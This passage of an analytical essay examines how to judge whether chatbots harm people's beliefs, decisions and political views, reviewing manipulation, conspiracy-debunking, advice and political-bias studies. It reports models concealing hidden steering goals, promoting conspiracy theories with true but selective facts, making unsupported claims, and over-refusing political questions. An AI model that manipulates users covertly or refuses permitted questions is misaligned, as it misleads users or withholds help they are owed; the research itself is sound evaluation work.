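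The measure also doesn't distinguish between directions of change. The researchers chose at random whether to promote the safe fund or the risky one, and counted a flip towards either as a success. Moving into the safe fund and moving out of it can't both be bad for the same investor, so the study shows that the model can change minds, but not how many of those changes were harmful. The study also found that in public policy, more manipulative cues didn't reliably lead to more persuasion. Because the measure doesn't separate harmful changes from other changes, this finding doesn't really test El-Sayed and colleagues' expectation that manipulation leads to worse outcomes.

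Counting cues also gives only a partial picture of the process. The model concealed its goal in both steering conditions. Finance participants in both conditions gave an average rating of 3.8 out of 5 when asked whether the model's main priority was helping them make the best decision for themselves. For accounts that stress hidden influence, this concealment is a reason to object to the non-explicit conversations too, even though most of the replies in the public policy ones contained no cue.

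### Judging the hidden motive

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) offer a framework, PUPPET, for first judging whether an influence is manipulative, based on how hidden it is, whether it exploits vulnerabilities and whether it targets the individual. They then judge whether the manipulation is right or wrong, based largely on whether the system's hidden incentive serves the user or some competing interest. They also consider how vulnerable the user is and how easily she could undo the result.

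In the study, 1,035 people in the US and the UK each chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with the language model GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges. The model had a harmful hidden incentive, a prosocial one or none, and in half of the six conditions it also had a profile of the user. With a harmful commercial incentive, it promoted sponsored products and unnecessary spending. With the prosocial version, it pointed out cheaper options and made objective comparisons. Before and after the conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a related statement, such as the claim that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments.

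Shen and colleagues then ran several existing automated methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion on the conversations. Only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with how far people's beliefs moved, and the correlation was weak (0.137). Language models did better when asked to predict the movement directly, with correlations of about 0.4 to 0.5, though some overestimated the change and others underestimated it. This agrees with the DeepMind result that manipulative language poorly predicts how much people change. In PUPPET, the average change was only 3.3 points, though individuals varied widely.

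Judging by motive accounts for why a salesman's advice is suspect even when it is good, which the other measures miss. But the incentive alone doesn't determine whether the user was worse off. For example, one of the study's statements is that AI can provide emotional or mental health support, which is at least sometimes true. A model that promotes this idea to make people dependent has a harmful incentive, but it could still lead a sceptical user to a more accurate belief.

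A prosocial incentive can be just as contestable. Some of the prosocial models encouraged rest and sustainable pacing, which might help an exhausted nurse but annoy an athlete a month before the Olympics. Shen and colleagues recognise that steering someone away from a considered choice may benefit society and still be paternalistic towards that person. The prosocial goals were also hidden, so Susser and colleagues could object to these conversations for the same reason they object to a well-meaning manipulator.

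### What European law prohibits

The European Union's AI Act sets a much higher bar. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour, or aims to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A separate clause covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, and it has the same harm requirement.

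Akbulut and colleagues say that Article 5 of the EU AI Act defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. More precisely, the article combines a process standard, an outcome standard and a counterfactual baseline, and its prohibition applies only to systems that fail all three. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices therefore distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects people's autonomy.

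Suppose the student's chatbot deliberately made up its statistics about lawyers. Article 5 would probably not apply if she became a contented carpenter, because there may be no significant harm even though the process was bad. It would probably not apply if she would have dropped law that winter anyway, because the chatbot didn't cause her decision, however miserable she is. It would probably also not apply if the chatbot had persuaded her with sound evidence and she had regretted the move for years, because there would be harm but no prohibited technique. The clause concerns decisions and behaviour, so it would not apply to someone whom a chatbot converted to a conspiracy theory but who never acted on it.

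A high threshold makes sense for a ban, since a law against every manipulative sentence would be impossible to enforce. It is less suitable for testing a model before release. Akbulut and colleagues set a lower threshold because they couldn't ethically cause participants significant harm, and because small harms to individuals may add up to a large one across a society. A developer who tested only for breaches of Article 5 could miss a chatbot that slightly misleads millions of people.

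## Judging changes in belief by truth and evidence

Most beliefs are easier to judge than preferences because we can check them against the facts, but a belief can be good or bad in several ways.

Suppose the student comes to believe that builders in her city can't find enough joiners. This change is good by the standard of accuracy if it brings her closer to the truth, and by the standard of justification if her confidence now fits the evidence better. It is good by the standard of understanding, or independence of mind, if she can now explain the shortage, answer objections and notice for herself when the facts change. A lucky guess can be accurate without being justified, and a pupil who has memorised a reliable textbook may have accurate and justified beliefs that she doesn't understand.

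### Scoring accuracy

A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. Write *p* for a person's confidence in a claim, from 0 to 1, and *o* for the truth, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Her error is

(*p* − *o*)².

The best possible error is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who answers 0.5 to everything always gets 0.25.

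Suppose that builders can't find enough joiners, and that talking to the chatbot raises the student's confidence in this from 0.3 to 0.6. Her error falls from (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 to (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If she had searched the web instead, she would have reached 0.7, with an error of 0.09. So the conversation reduced her error by 0.33 from its starting level, but left it 0.07 higher than a search would have. On the counterfactual account of harm, the chatbot harmed her slightly if she would otherwise have searched.

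Squaring the error rewards honesty. If someone thinks a claim has probability *q* of being true but reports *p*, the error she should expect is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*),

which is smallest when *p* = *q*. The plain distance between *p* and *o* doesn't have this property. A person who is 60% sure would expect a distance of 0.48 if she said so, but only 0.4 if she claimed to be certain.

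The choice between these two measures can determine whether a change in belief counts as an improvement. Suppose a person is 50% confident in each of two true claims, and a chatbot raises her confidence in one to 90% and lowers it in the other to 20%. Her average distance from the truth falls from 0.5 to 0.45, but her average Brier error rises from 0.25 to 0.325, because squaring gives large errors more weight. Someone also has to decide which claims to include and how much each one matters. If all claims count equally, a chatbot that corrects ten mistakes about film stars and creates one about a medicine improves the user's average score.

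### Chatbots compared with search engines

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used both baselines in the joiner example. The researchers asked 1,147 people in the UK how far they agreed with 16 statements, half of them true, about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Each person then researched two of the four topics, using either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral), and rated the statements again. The two topics a person didn't research showed how much their answers would have changed anyway.

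Doing research moved people towards the true statements and away from the false ones. In the researchers' statistical model, the coefficient for this gain was 0.26, and the coefficient for the difference between chatbots and search was only 0.02. These coefficients are not points on the agreement scale. Chatbots were therefore better than no research and about as good as search. They were also slightly quicker, at 18 minutes for both topics compared with nearly 20 for search.

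The evidence that the two methods are equally good is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The researchers had decided in advance to treat differences of up to 0.05 in either direction as negligible. To show that the difference is negligible, the whole 95% interval should fall within that range, but it runs from −0.09 to 0.13. Search could be better by about a third of the average gain, or chatbots by about half of it.

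In a second experiment with 1,711 people, the researchers told GPT-4o either to flatter users' existing views or to argue for a side chosen at random. Neither instruction detectably changed what people believed. That is somewhat reassuring, but a model arguing for random sides could move some people towards the truth and others away from it, and these effects could partly cancel out in the average.

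Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, found a similar pattern in two nationally representative US samples, one asked about crime rates and the other about vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no help, but not substantively more than people who used Google. However, ChatGPT users understood the material better than Google users, so the chatbot may have an advantage if the standard is understanding, even though the two differ little in accuracy.

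Search is also changing as a baseline. Luettgau and colleagues note that most search engines now show AI-generated summaries, so comparing a chatbot with search increasingly means comparing one AI system with another.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) is the best-known evidence that chatbots can correct false beliefs. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory or, in the control group, discussed an unrelated topic. The debunking conversations reduced belief by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false.

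In 2026, the journal *Science* published an expression of concern about the study. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the authors had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data that September. The data cover 2,044 people instead of 2,190, and the reduction is still about 20%. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* adds that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

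Later experiments tested what made the conversations work. *Just the facts* tried eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people and found that most made little difference. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, with 955 people, found that the effect doesn't depend on people knowing that the messenger is an AI. The effect seems to come mainly from the facts and evidence, as someone who cares about justification would hope.

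Studies of whether AI can reduce belief in election fraud have had mixed results. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US election. Conversations with an AI reduced their confidence in those claims more than an unrelated chat or simply being told that the claims were wrong. *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud* found that participants' views did not change. The chatbot in that study strayed from its instructions and made unsupported claims, which may explain the difference, but the result is a reason not to assume that every chatbot would succeed.

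All these studies count a fall in belief as an improvement, which is right only if the theories are false, and some conspiracies are real. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) checked the theories their participants had named and classified 91% as false, 2% as true and the rest as somewhere in between. A chatbot that argued against every conspiracy theory would make people more accurate on average but mislead those whose theory was true.

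### True beliefs with bad support

Suppose the chatbot convinces the student of the joiner shortage by telling her that half the city's joiners retired last year. The shortage is real, but the statistic is made up. Her belief about the shortage has improved if we judge it only by accuracy, but not if we judge it by justification, because she has no real evidence for her new confidence.

Someone who cares only about accuracy can reply that we should score all her beliefs, including her new false belief about retirement, which may have lowered her overall accuracy. This reply works for invented statistics, but not for an argument that draws a bad inference from true statements. If the chatbot had said that one local joiner has a long waiting list, and she had taken this as proof of a shortage across the city, she would have gained two true beliefs and no false ones.

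Her reasoning still matters in that case, because the same kind of argument would have convinced her of a shortage that didn't exist. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes a study in which a more conversational chatbot won more trust even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". A friendly tone isn't evidence, and people who believe true claims because of it will believe false ones for the same reason. A test that includes only true claims wouldn't reveal this.

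Justification has the opposite weakness, because good evidence can lead people away from the truth. A doctor who told a patient in 1970 that stress had caused her ulcer gave her a well-supported but false belief. Judged by accuracy, the patient was worse off than if she had formed no belief about the cause. That seems unfair as a criticism of the doctor, but it correctly describes what happened to the patient.

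### True facts that mislead

Aircraft can leave trails that last for hours, and governments have secretly seeded clouds. A chatbot could tell someone both facts without explaining how ordinary condensation trails form, and bring her closer to believing that planes are spraying the public with chemicals. Her beliefs would become less accurate even though everything the chatbot told her was true.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues showed that this happens. They asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, and the second used the standard version. In the third, the researchers told the standard version to use only accurate and truthful arguments. They measured belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

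| | Safeguards removed | Standard | Told to be accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in belief when the model argued for the theory | +13.6 | +11.9 | +4.6 |
| Change in belief when it argued against | −12.1 | −12.9 | −11.0 |
| False claims when it argued for | 26.5% | 22.8% | 5.9% |
| False claims when it argued against | 11.8% | 4.5% | 4.0% |

Participants in the first experiment started with an average rating of 55. If we treat that rating as a probability and assume the theory is false, the Brier error of someone who started there and moved by the average amount would rise from 0.30 to 0.47 after the misleading conversation, or fall to 0.18 after the debunking one.

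Telling the model to be accurate made it about two-thirds less effective at misleading people, partly because it sometimes argued against the theory instead. But the model still raised belief by 4.6 points. In the quarter of misleading conversations whose claims were most accurate, belief rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the three experiments. The researchers call the accuracy of individual claims "local" truth and the accuracy of the overall conclusion "global" truth. Many conversations that leave people with worse beliefs would pass a test of local truth.

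These cases also show that justification needs a more careful definition. The person who hears about trails and cloud seeding may respond sensibly to what she has been shown, so her new confidence fits that evidence but not all the evidence she could easily have found. By choosing what she saw, the chatbot made her less justified if justification means fitting the evidence reasonably available, but it did nothing wrong if justification means fitting the evidence she has.

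We also can't rely on users to report the problem. In the first experiment, people rated the model's arguments as stronger when it promoted the theory, and said they had learned more from it. A developer who used those ratings as the standard would prefer the misleading version. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, belief fell to 5.8 points below where it had started. Participants therefore left with slightly more accurate beliefs than they came with, but real users would get no such correction.

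In a fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when told to promote a theory. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points.

### Scoring the chatbot instead of the listener

It is often easier to check what a chatbot said than what people believe afterwards. In experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 19 models tried to persuade 76,977 people in the UK on 707 political issues, and the researchers rated the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims.

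The models persuaded best when they gave the most information. Telling them to focus on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points compared with a control group, while just telling them to be persuasive moved people by 8.3. But their claims became less accurate as they made more of them. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate.

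A listener in the information condition therefore heard at least 15 accurate claims and 9 inaccurate ones, compared with at most 8 accurate and about 2 inaccurate. Her conversation was worse by the share of claims that were true, but it included about twice as many true claims. Whether she ended up better informed depends on which claims she believed and remembered, which Hackenburg and colleagues didn't measure. They measured agreement with political opinions, most of which can't be scored as true or false.

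The errors don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made slightly more false claims but didn't persuade people any better. This suggests that developers could remove many of the errors without making the models less persuasive. That would be an improvement by the standard of accuracy, but it wouldn't address objections to the persuasion itself.

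### A truth that makes someone miserable

A widower asks a chatbot whether an earlier scan would have saved his wife. The chatbot tells him, correctly and with good evidence, that it probably would have. He fully understands the explanation, and he hardly sleeps for a year.

All three standards count this change as an improvement. If we measure his welfare by how he feels, it was a harm. People who think knowledge is good in itself will say he both gained and lost something, but they would still have to weigh a true belief about a scan against a year of misery, and a Brier score measures only the accuracy of the belief.

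The example shows that a more accurate belief is better in one respect only. That doesn't mean the chatbot should have lied, since he asked the question and might be angry to discover later that it had soothed him with a falsehood. The chatbot could also have asked how much he wanted to know, or told him that nobody could have known at the time that he should ask for a scan, if that was true. It would be a mistake to call either conversation beneficial or harmful without saying whether we are judging what he knows or how he feels.

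### When there is no answer to check against

The Brier score needs a value for *o*, which sometimes nobody knows yet. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of Charlie Kirk, a political activist, in September 2025. The public then knew almost nothing about the first gunman's motives and only a little about the second's.

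The researchers recruited 472 people for the first experiment and 1,042 for the second, all of whom suspected a conspiracy. Some discussed it with a model that tried to change their minds, some read a list of the known facts, and some chatted about an unrelated subject. On a scale from 0 to 100, the debunking conversation left belief about 7 points lower than the unrelated chat in both experiments, and about 6 points lower than the list. So the choice between these baselines hardly affects the verdict.

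In the conversations about Trump, the model relied less on facts and logic than it did with older theories, and more on pointing out how much was still unknown. This is an appeal to justification, because a person who is 80% sure of a plot three days after a shooting is too confident for the evidence, even if investigators later discover a plot. If we judged the conversation by accuracy, we would have to wait for the investigation, which could show that the conversation made the person's belief less accurate.

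Evidence about longer-term effects is less clear. Two months after the first experiment, when police found a second gunman near Trump, people who had had the debunking conversation were less likely to suspect that someone was hiding the truth. After the Kirk experiment, the researchers found no significant effect on beliefs about a later shooting at a church, although general belief in conspiracies was about 3 points lower.

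In other cases experts have the evidence but disagree about what it shows, as economists do about how many jobs a large rise in the minimum wage would cost. We can still ask whether a person's confidence reflects the disagreement. A chatbot that moves someone from 95% to 60% sure has probably improved her belief, whichever economists are right. But someone has to decide which experts count, and people who distrust the chosen experts will reject the judgment.

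Questions of value are harder still, because if the student comes to think that making furniture is a worthier life than practising law, there is no agreed fact to put in place of *o*. Some philosophers believe that such claims are true or false, but they have no agreed set of correct answers either. Many experiments on belief also detect changes of this kind. In the study by Luettgau and colleagues, researching a topic, by either method, also made people agree more with progressive views and less with conservative ones. We can't judge from an accuracy score whether that was an improvement, and a shift in support for a policy usually involves both facts and values.

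### True advice that leads to worse decisions

Advice can make a person's beliefs more accurate and still lead her to a worse decision than she would have made without it. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, prove this for a perfectly rational person who knows exactly how reliable the advice is. It happens because the advice changes what she investigates next.

In their model, a person starts with a belief *μ*₀ about which of several possible states the world is in. She can gather information, at a cost, before she acts. Write *G*(*μ*) for the average payoff of her final action if she starts from belief *μ* and gathers whatever information she thinks is worth the cost. This payoff leaves out the cost itself. AI advice moves her to a new belief *μ*ᵧ with probability *α*ᵧ before she gathers anything, so the effect of the advice, compared with having no AI, is

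Δ*G* = Σᵧ *α*ᵧ*G*(*μ*ᵧ) − *G*(*μ*₀).

A rational person's possible new beliefs must average to her old one. So if *G* is convex, meaning that its graph never rises above a straight line between two of its points, the sum can't be less than *G*(*μ*₀) and advice never does harm. If *G* isn't convex, some advice will do harm.

Chen and colleagues prove that *G* is always convex when there are only two possible states. A belief is then a single number, such as the probability that a patient is ill, and advice can only push it up or down. With three states, advice can also settle one distinction between states and so discourage its recipient from investigating another.

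Their example is a doctor who has to decide whether to treat a patient. Leaving a patient untreated has a payoff of 0. Treatment helps mild cases a little (1) and severe cases a lot (3), but it harms a third group (−3). Without an AI, she orders some tests. The AI then tells her, always correctly, whether the case is severe. For every 1,000 patients, the example's numbers work out as follows:

| Patients | Number | Payoff of treating one | Treated without the AI | Treated with the AI |
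|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 300 | 1 | 133 | 0 |
| Harmed by treatment | 600 | −3 | 9 | 0 |
| Severe | 100 | 3 | 86 | 100 |
| Total payoff | | | 364 | 300 |

When the AI says that a case isn't severe, the doctor thinks there is a one-third chance that treatment would help a little and a two-thirds chance that it would do harm. Testing could at best let her treat the mild cases, and she decides this isn't worth the cost, so she stops testing. As a result, 133 patients with mild cases whom she would have treated go untreated. The AI leads to treatment for 14 more patients with severe cases, but the total payoff falls by 17.6%.

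The Brier score doesn't reflect this loss. For a question with three possible answers, the score is the sum of the squared errors for all three. The doctor's average error is 0.54 before she learns anything, and it falls to 0.40 whether she does her own tests or listens to the AI. Her beliefs are equally accurate either way, but about different things, and she learns more of what she needs for the decision from her own tests.

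The verdict also depends on whether we count the effort of testing. Without the AI, that effort is worth 244 points per 1,000 patients, and subtracting it leaves a net payoff of 120. With the AI, the doctor has no testing effort to subtract, so her payoff stays at 300. By that standard the AI is a large benefit. Chen and colleagues leave the effort out because whoever evaluates decisions often can't see it, and patients would presumably also care more about their treatment than about the doctor's workload.

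More informative advice doesn't always lead to better decisions. Chen and colleagues show that whenever some advice does harm, there is a way to make advice steadily more informative, starting from none, so that decisions first get worse and then better. Advice that fully revealed the true state would always be best. Advice can do harm when it is good enough to stop people from checking but not good enough to replace the checks.

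The theorem shows that this kind of harm is possible, not that it is common. The guarantee for two states also holds only if the person is rational, so it doesn't cover someone who trusts a chatbot too much. And a yes-or-no question can involve more than two states. The doctor only had to decide whether to treat, but three kinds of patient mattered to her decision. Chen and colleagues recommend that anyone evaluating an AI adviser record how much people go on to test, search and verify, as well as what they finally decide.

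### Belief offloading

The doctor stopped investigating because she had concluded that continuing wasn't worthwhile. People can also stop because asking a chatbot has become a habit. In *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) define belief offloading as relying on an outside system to form, maintain or revise one's beliefs. This has wider effects than saving a phone number instead of memorizing it, because a belief guides what a person does and what else she comes to believe.

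They give three conditions:

- Uptake: the person adopts the belief at least partly because of what the AI system produced.
- Formation: she reasons from the belief or acts on it.
- Integration: the belief persists and continues to guide her in other situations.

In one example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, and it suggests Waitrose, an upmarket supermarket. She shops there for months and gradually comes to see herself as a Waitrose sort of person, although her own values might have led her to a cheaper shop. Everything the chatbot told her may have been true. Waitrose does sell groceries, and a test of her beliefs about supermarkets might show that they were all correct.

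The three conditions are far too broad to define harm. A patient might learn from a chatbot that bacteria cause most stomach ulcers, take antibiotics and remember the fact for life. Her case meets all three conditions, but she is better off. People also get most of their beliefs from doctors, newspapers and encyclopedias. Guingrich and colleagues answer that a chatbot does more than pass on a belief someone else holds. They are right that it generates and frames the belief in a way the person wouldn't have arrived at alone, but a good teacher also does this.

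The harm seems to lie in what the person can no longer do. Suppose two trainee nurses are both 90% confident of the right dose of a drug. One can explain how the dose depends on the patient's weight and kidney function, while the other always asks a chatbot and remembers its answer. Their beliefs have the same Brier error, and since the chatbot is reliable, both may be justified. But when a patient with failing kidneys arrives and the chatbot's answer doesn't account for this, only the first nurse is likely to notice.

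Researchers could look for this difference by taking the chatbot away and asking people to explain their answer, apply it to a new case, or respond to evidence that the chatbot was wrong. They should also measure confidence separately from knowledge, because people can feel that they understand a subject when they have only read a clear answer. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) measured the two separately in a study of 397 political conversations with a chatbot.

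Whether losing such an ability is a harm depends on the baseline and on what the ability was for. Few people mind that they can no longer do long division quickly. The loss matters more when a nurse needs the ability at work or a citizen needs it to decide how to vote. It also matters more when many people rely on the same few systems. If a thousand nurses each misremember a dose, their mistakes will differ and colleagues will catch many of them. If they all ask the same chatbot, they may make the same mistake on the same day, even though they had been more accurate on average until then.

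## Judging changes in political views

Suppose a citizen talks to a chatbot about a $20 minimum wage, and her support for it rises from 4 to 7 on a scale from 0 to 10. Her view, like most political views, mixes beliefs with preferences, so we can judge only part of the change by its accuracy.

Political views, like career choices, mix facts and values, but they are harder to judge because they affect other people. The student's parents may wish she had stayed in law, but they can hardly deny that the decision is hers. A minimum wage applies to everyone, and many of the citizen's neighbours will think her move from 4 to 7 was for the worse. Anyone who judges whether the chatbot improved her view probably also has a view on the minimum wage. A standard based on which policies are right would be useless to people who disagree about them, so the main proposals are ways to judge influence without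 saying which side is right.

### Four standards that can conflict

Four such standards are common:

- No net shift: average support for a policy, party or candidate stays where it was.
- Equal treatment: the chatbot gives opposing viewpoints the same help, depth and respect.
- Accuracy: people's beliefs about the factual parts of the question get closer to the truth.
- Fair process: views change as they would in a process that people on all sides could accept.

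Suppose a town of 1,000 adults will vote on a nuclear power station, and 400 support it. Many opponents wrongly believe that nuclear power has killed more people than coal per unit of electricity. A random sample of residents spends a weekend hearing from experts on both sides, and support in the sample rises from 40% to 55%.

Chatbot A gives the best arguments on both sides and the correct figures, and support in the town rises to 600. Chatbot B declines to discuss the vote. Chatbot C writes equally long and confident cases for and against, and repeats the false claim about coal in the case against. With B or C, support stays at 400.

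| Standard | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Chatbot C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No net shift | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Equal treatment | Disputed, since it corrects only the opponents' mistake | Passes | Passes |
| Accuracy | Passes | Fails, since the mistake remains | Fails |
| Fair process | Passes, roughly | Fails | Fails |

Similarly, in the study by Luettgau and colleagues, researching a topic made people's beliefs more accurate and their political views more progressive, whether they used a chatbot or a search engine. To prevent that shift, a developer would have to make the chatbot less informative or have it steer people back toward their earlier views.

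"No net shift" is an attractive standard because a company whose product talks to millions of voters shouldn't be moving elections. But it takes current support as the baseline, however that support came about. If a dishonest advertising campaign cut support for the power station by ten points last week, a chatbot that leaves support at that lower level passes. A chatbot also passes if it turns 200 supporters into opponents and 200 opponents into supporters, because the changes cancel out.

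### Why perfect neutrality is impossible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They argue that no AI system can achieve it, because neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which some political movements reject. Moderate views are also political, so no point on the political spectrum is neutral. Silence favours whichever side is already stronger. If a chatbot refuses to discuss the power station, for example, the campaign with more money for advertising benefits. Nor could anyone confirm that a system was neutral, because its political consequences are uncertain and nobody can be sure of its designers' intentions.

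There are also technical obstacles to neutrality. The text that models learn from has political leanings, and so do the people who rate their answers. Because a model's output is partly random, it can be neutral on average and still give a slanted answer in a particular conversation.

These arguments show that nobody can be neutral between all possible views, but a chatbot may still be able to be neutral between two candidates who both accept free elections, much as a referee can be neutral between two teams while enforcing the rules of football. Fisher and colleagues grant that one form of neutrality may be possible for people who accept the values it depends on, and they follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree. For developers, the argument about silence matters most, because refusing to talk about politics looks like the safest policy.

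Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways to approximate neutrality. The first four apply to single answers, the next three to a whole system, and the last to all the AI systems people use.

| Approximation | What it involves | A drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declining to answer | Can keep people from learning their rights |
| Avoidance | Giving related information without answering | Can confuse people or seem to endorse the facts it mentions |
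| Reasonable pluralism | Presenting all reasonable viewpoints | Someone has to decide which are reasonable |
| Output transparency | Labelling a slanted answer as slanted | The answer may still persuade |
| Uniform neutrality | Treating all users and comparable topics alike | Ignores what a particular user needs |
| Reflective neutrality | Mirroring each user's own leaning | May reinforce it |
| System transparency | Publishing the system's leanings | People who know about a bias can still be swayed by it |
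| Neutrality through diversity | Having many systems with different leanings | People may get contradictory answers, and unsafe systems may spread |

Uniform and reflective neutrality are opposite approximations of political neutrality. A uniformly neutral system gives a socialist and a conservative the same answer, while a reflectively neutral one gives each an answer that suits their politics. Calling a chatbot "approximately neutral" therefore means little unless its developer says which approximation it uses.

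The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) tested how ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations affects the political slant of its answers. In the last days before the 2026 US midterm elections, 160 users in five states asked the same election questions in their own accounts, with memory switched on and then off. Two AI judges rated the slant of each answer from −3 (Democratic) to +3 (Republican). In the preliminary results, switching memory on moved answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, roughly a tenth of a point on the judges' scale. Only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate outright, and the slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasised. The shift is a small failure by the standard of uniform neutrality, but reflective neutrality would call for a larger shift.

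Fisher and colleagues also tested how several models handled different kinds of political question, having decided beforehand which response each kind deserved. For 48 questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, they wanted direct answers rather than a range of viewpoints. GPT-4o answered 64.6% directly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several viewpoints on 68.8% and avoided 16.7%, which they considered overcautious. Deciding which questions should get direct answers is itself partly political. Few people want a chatbot to present the case for slavery, but the declaration also includes rights to social security and paid holidays, which political parties disagree about.

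### How OpenAI and Anthropic measure bias

Both companies mainly test for equal treatment. In OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the stated aim is that ChatGPT should have no political bias in any direction. OpenAI wrote about 500 prompts, covering 100 topics with five prompts each, which range from emotionally charged liberal questions through neutral ones to charged conservative ones. A version of GPT-5 then graded the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, by looking for five faults:

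- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- expressing political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several legitimate viewpoints exist
- refusing to discuss a political question without a valid reason

The two GPT-5 models tested scored about 30% lower on bias than OpenAI's earlier models, whose worst scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. Charged prompts produced more bias than neutral ones, and charged liberal prompts produced the most. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero.

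OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That figure is hard to interpret because most responses have nothing to do with politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that 5.75% of US conversations on its consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues. If the same share of ChatGPT's responses did, 0.01% of all responses would be about 0.17% of the political ones, or one in 600, which is still low but 17 times the published rate.

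Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) mainly measures "even-handedness". Testers give a model two requests on the same topic from opposing sides, such as one for a persuasive essay on Democratic health policy and one for the same on Republican health policy. The model scores well if both answers are similarly deep, engaged and well supported. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers to 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. According to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on a machine-run news site, Anthropic has since reported 99% for its Claude 5.5 models.

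GPT-5 agreed with Claude's grades on 92% of pairs, which lessens the concern about a company's own model grading its competitors. Human graders in a similar test agreed with each other only 85% of the time. The models' grades differed partly because they applied different standards of equal treatment. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude Appendix* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

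Equal treatment can conflict with accuracy, because rewarding a model for giving both sides similarly strong evidence makes sense only when the available evidence is similarly strong. If one user asks for an essay arguing that fraud decided the 2020 US election and another asks for an essay arguing that it didn't, a model can make the two equally convincing only by exaggerating the evidence for the first or understating the evidence for the second. Anthropic separately asks Claude to be factually accurate, and to give multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only where there are multiple "legitimate" viewpoints. Both companies therefore have to decide which disputes are unsettled.

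Anthropic also comes close to adopting "no net shift" in training. It has trained Claude to avoid rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views" and to treat pushing people to challenge their perspectives as not its place. The word "unduly" implies that some influence is acceptable, but the document doesn't define the term. Neither company's test measures whether users change their minds, so a model could get a perfect score and still change public opinion substantially.

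Other measures of bias produce different results. The Washington Post examined chatbots' answers on about 29 sensitive issues, according to a report in the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026). Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments 43% of the time and arguments from both sides 47% of the time. It never gave only right-leaning arguments. A model that leans left when nobody specifies a side could still score well on even-handedness if it writes equally good essays for each side on request.

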